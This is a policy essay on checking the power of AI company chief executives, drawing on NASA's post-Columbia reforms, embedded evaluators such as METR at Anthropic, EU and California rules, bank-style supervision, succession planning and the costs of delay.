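During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam struck its wing. NASA engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule required proof that it was safe. The safety staff also depended on the shuttle program for funding.

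The board recommended a separate technical authority that would set engineering requirements and alone decide when to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for budgets or launch dates. NASA created one, then reorganized it in 2006 so that engineering, safety and medical experts each had a separate reporting line to the agency's leadership.

A serious test came that June, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two men accepted this and didn't appeal. The flight went well, but that doesn't show he was right, since even a flight with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster usually succeeds. The technical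 authority didn't stop Griffin, but it made him take the decision openly, in his own name and against written objections.

In early 2009 the engineers had more success. Their doubts about a valve delayed a launch by about a month while NASA ran more tests. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia came home safely, but this is weaker evidence for the reforms than it sounds. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already

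(111/113)²² = 0.68

or 68%.

An AI company could copy NASA by giving its head of safety a budget from the board and a job that the chief executive can't take away. The main drawback is that few engineers can judge a frontier model, and those who spend all their time checking other people's work may lose touch with how the company now builds its models.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), these evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.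 Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove material in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI announced in November that it had reached terms with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. "Confidential" may cover much more than Anthropic's categories do. A delay can matter as much as a removal if the finding concerns a model due out next week.

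The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much the public learns, because a company gives up little by waiving its rights over material it doesn't mind publishing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block it altogether, yet Anthropic removed nothing. For a bigger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The first review relied only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the second drew on figures that competitors would want.

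METR did catch a slant in Anthropic's public August report that would have been very hard to detect without the private version. The public report described AI's boost to the company's research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording understated the acceleration without contradicting Anthropic's best estimate.

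METR was also uncertain about its estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up factor near 1.3 or 3. Using benchmark scores, METR estimated 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that readers have to take a lot of this on trust.

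METR published its review 16 weeks after the cutoff date of Anthropic's August report. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, so that outsiders can tell when the checking is falling behind.

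SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom use the same building. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The acceleration study partly supports each point. By Bot Mutiny's account, the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

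Yet METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it criticized Anthropic in public while acknowledging that this could affect its access to companies. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) issued two versions of its review of the previous Risk Report, the second of which anticipated changes that METR said it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. In Bovens's terms, METR can find things out and ask Anthropic to justify itself, but it can't impose any penalty beyond embarrassment.

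Evaluators also give thieves another place to look for secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a lot of credit on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Keeping the evidence on Anthropic's own laptops should reduce this risk.

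Fear of leaks can also make an evaluator's work harder to check. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information because it might speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. A government body that can keep secrets might be able to check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that other people can repeat.

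Anthropic has compared these evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank regulator can do more than publish findings. It can warn a bank, then issue an order, and eventually revoke its license. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving AI evaluators similar powers by contract. All the companies would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, and the chief executive couldn't dismiss her.

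Even strong powers don't help if nobody uses them. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in March 2023. It later asked for more powers, including a senior managers regime of its own.

### Duties from outside

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to divide responsibility for the most serious risks among four roles: overseeing the risks, managing them day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. It also asks companies to give the people in these roles enough resources. This makes it harder to claim afterward that nobody was responsible for safety, but the code doesn't require that any of these people be able to overrule the chief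 executive. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act, the law behind the code, binds companies whether or not they sign, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees who report concerns. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the company punishes an employee and she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

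Large developers must also offer staff an anonymous way to report such problems, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, which makes this one of the few rules that plainly allow for wrongdoing by the chief executive.

The protection is narrow, though. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem outside that role may have to rely on weaker general laws. It protects reports to the authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to an outside evaluator. That gap matters after OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. The protection also works mainly after the event, so by the time a researcher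 wins her case two years later, the model may have long since been released.

The newest commitments are voluntary and come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the standards require. Each company will hire its own auditor. Enron also paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars while Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

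### When the leader is away

Bank supervisors plan for important people to be absent and sometimes insist on it. The US Federal Reserve advises banks to make employees in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks away each year. The main purpose is to expose fraud, because a trader who hides losses often has to adjust the books every day. The absence also shows which work stops without the employee.

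An AI company could transfer all of its chief executive's powers over models to a deputy for two weeks. The board would list decisions that stalled or that staff quietly took to the chief executive anyway. This would cause some awkwardness and a few delays.

Britain also has a rule for sudden absences. Under the original version of the Senior Managers Regime, someone could cover for a senior manager for up to 12 weeks without regulators' approval if the absence was temporary or unforeseen. An AI company could add a limit on what the stand-in can do. If the chief executive is in surgery, the deputy could stop any training run alone but would need the board's agreement to start one or release a model. A deputy with poor judgment could waste money but would find it harder to do something irreversible.

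If Jared Kaplan succeeded Dario Amodei, he might not hold both of Anthropic's signatures, because Brinsa describes Sam McCandlish as the current Responsible Scaling Officer. But Kaplan and McCandlish are both co-founders, so the second signature would add less independence than it might appear to.

Financial remedies for key-person risk work less well. Insurance on a chief executive's life pays the company if he dies, but it doesn't replace his judgment. Investment funds often have a clause that halts new investments if certain partners leave, until the investors approve what happens next. An AI company could adopt a similar clause that halts its largest training runs if its chief executive leaves. This would protect against a careless successor, but it would also give a superstar chief executive even more bargaining power, because directors would know that dismissing him would stop the company's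 most important work.

A board can write a succession plan without the chief executive's consent. It can't easily make him prepare someone to take over.

### Delay and deference

Slower decisions are the most obvious cost of all this. Suppose a pause costs $2 million a day, a proper check takes three days, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. The pause is worth its $6 million whenever the chance of an accident that it would prevent is above

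6 million / 10 billion = 0.0006

or 0.06%. For very dangerous models, then, a few days' delay is usually cheap. It can be expensive when the company needs to act quickly to prevent harm, for example by installing a fix while attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A reasonable solution is to let one person stop a run or restrict a model immediately, and to require more people to agree before the company starts or releases anything.

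Spreading judgment can also blur responsibility, since each of five approvers may assume the other four have read the report. The British approach addresses this well by making one named person responsible for the decision. Others have the right to object to it or stop it, but they don't share responsibility for it.

A harder objection to answer is that people will defer to the founder whatever the organization chart looks like. Creating a new committee doesn't make its members admire the founder any less. One remedy that takes little effort is to collect everyone's estimate in writing before the leader speaks. In the earlier example, the eight employees could still have moved toward their founder's estimate, but the board would have learned that five of them started above the company's limit.

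Some organizations appoint a person to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Catholic Church, which for about four centuries had an official who argued against each candidate for sainthood. After a 1983 reform stripped the office of its power, canonizations rose sharply. This suggests that the office had limited them, but John Paul II, who made the reform, may simply have wanted more saints. An official objector's arguments can also become a ritual that people discount, as Johnson's advisers learned to do with doubters.

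### What a chief executive can switch off

| Arrangement | If the chief executive opposes it |
|---|---|
| Voluntary decision register | He can refuse to keep one unless the board insists |
| Rules like the Senior Managers Regime | They still apply, because regulators enforce them |
| Independent technical staff | They can still object, but he may overrule them, and he can replace them unless the board protects their jobs and budget |
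| Embedded evaluators | They can publish what they have learned, subject to redactions, but the company can end their access |
| EU duties | They still apply, though they don't give anyone a veto |
| California's whistleblower protection | It still applies, mostly after the event |
| White House commitments | They depend on his cooperation and on pressure from the government |
| Succession plan | The board can adopt one, but he can refuse to prepare a successor |

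The arrangements in the table that rely on a board are much weaker at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace the directors. Only outside law binds such a founder against his will. The laws now in force mostly require companies to assign roles, publish information and not retaliate against whistleblowers. None gives an employee or an evaluator the right to stop a release.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify AI companies, and certified companies would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A chief executive could legally refuse to take part, but would have to explain to investors why he had turned down the protection. Competition among certifiers might produce better methods than a single regulator would,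 but it might also lead them to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards. Those safeguards would work only if officials were willing to act against a certifier that the largest AI companies liked.
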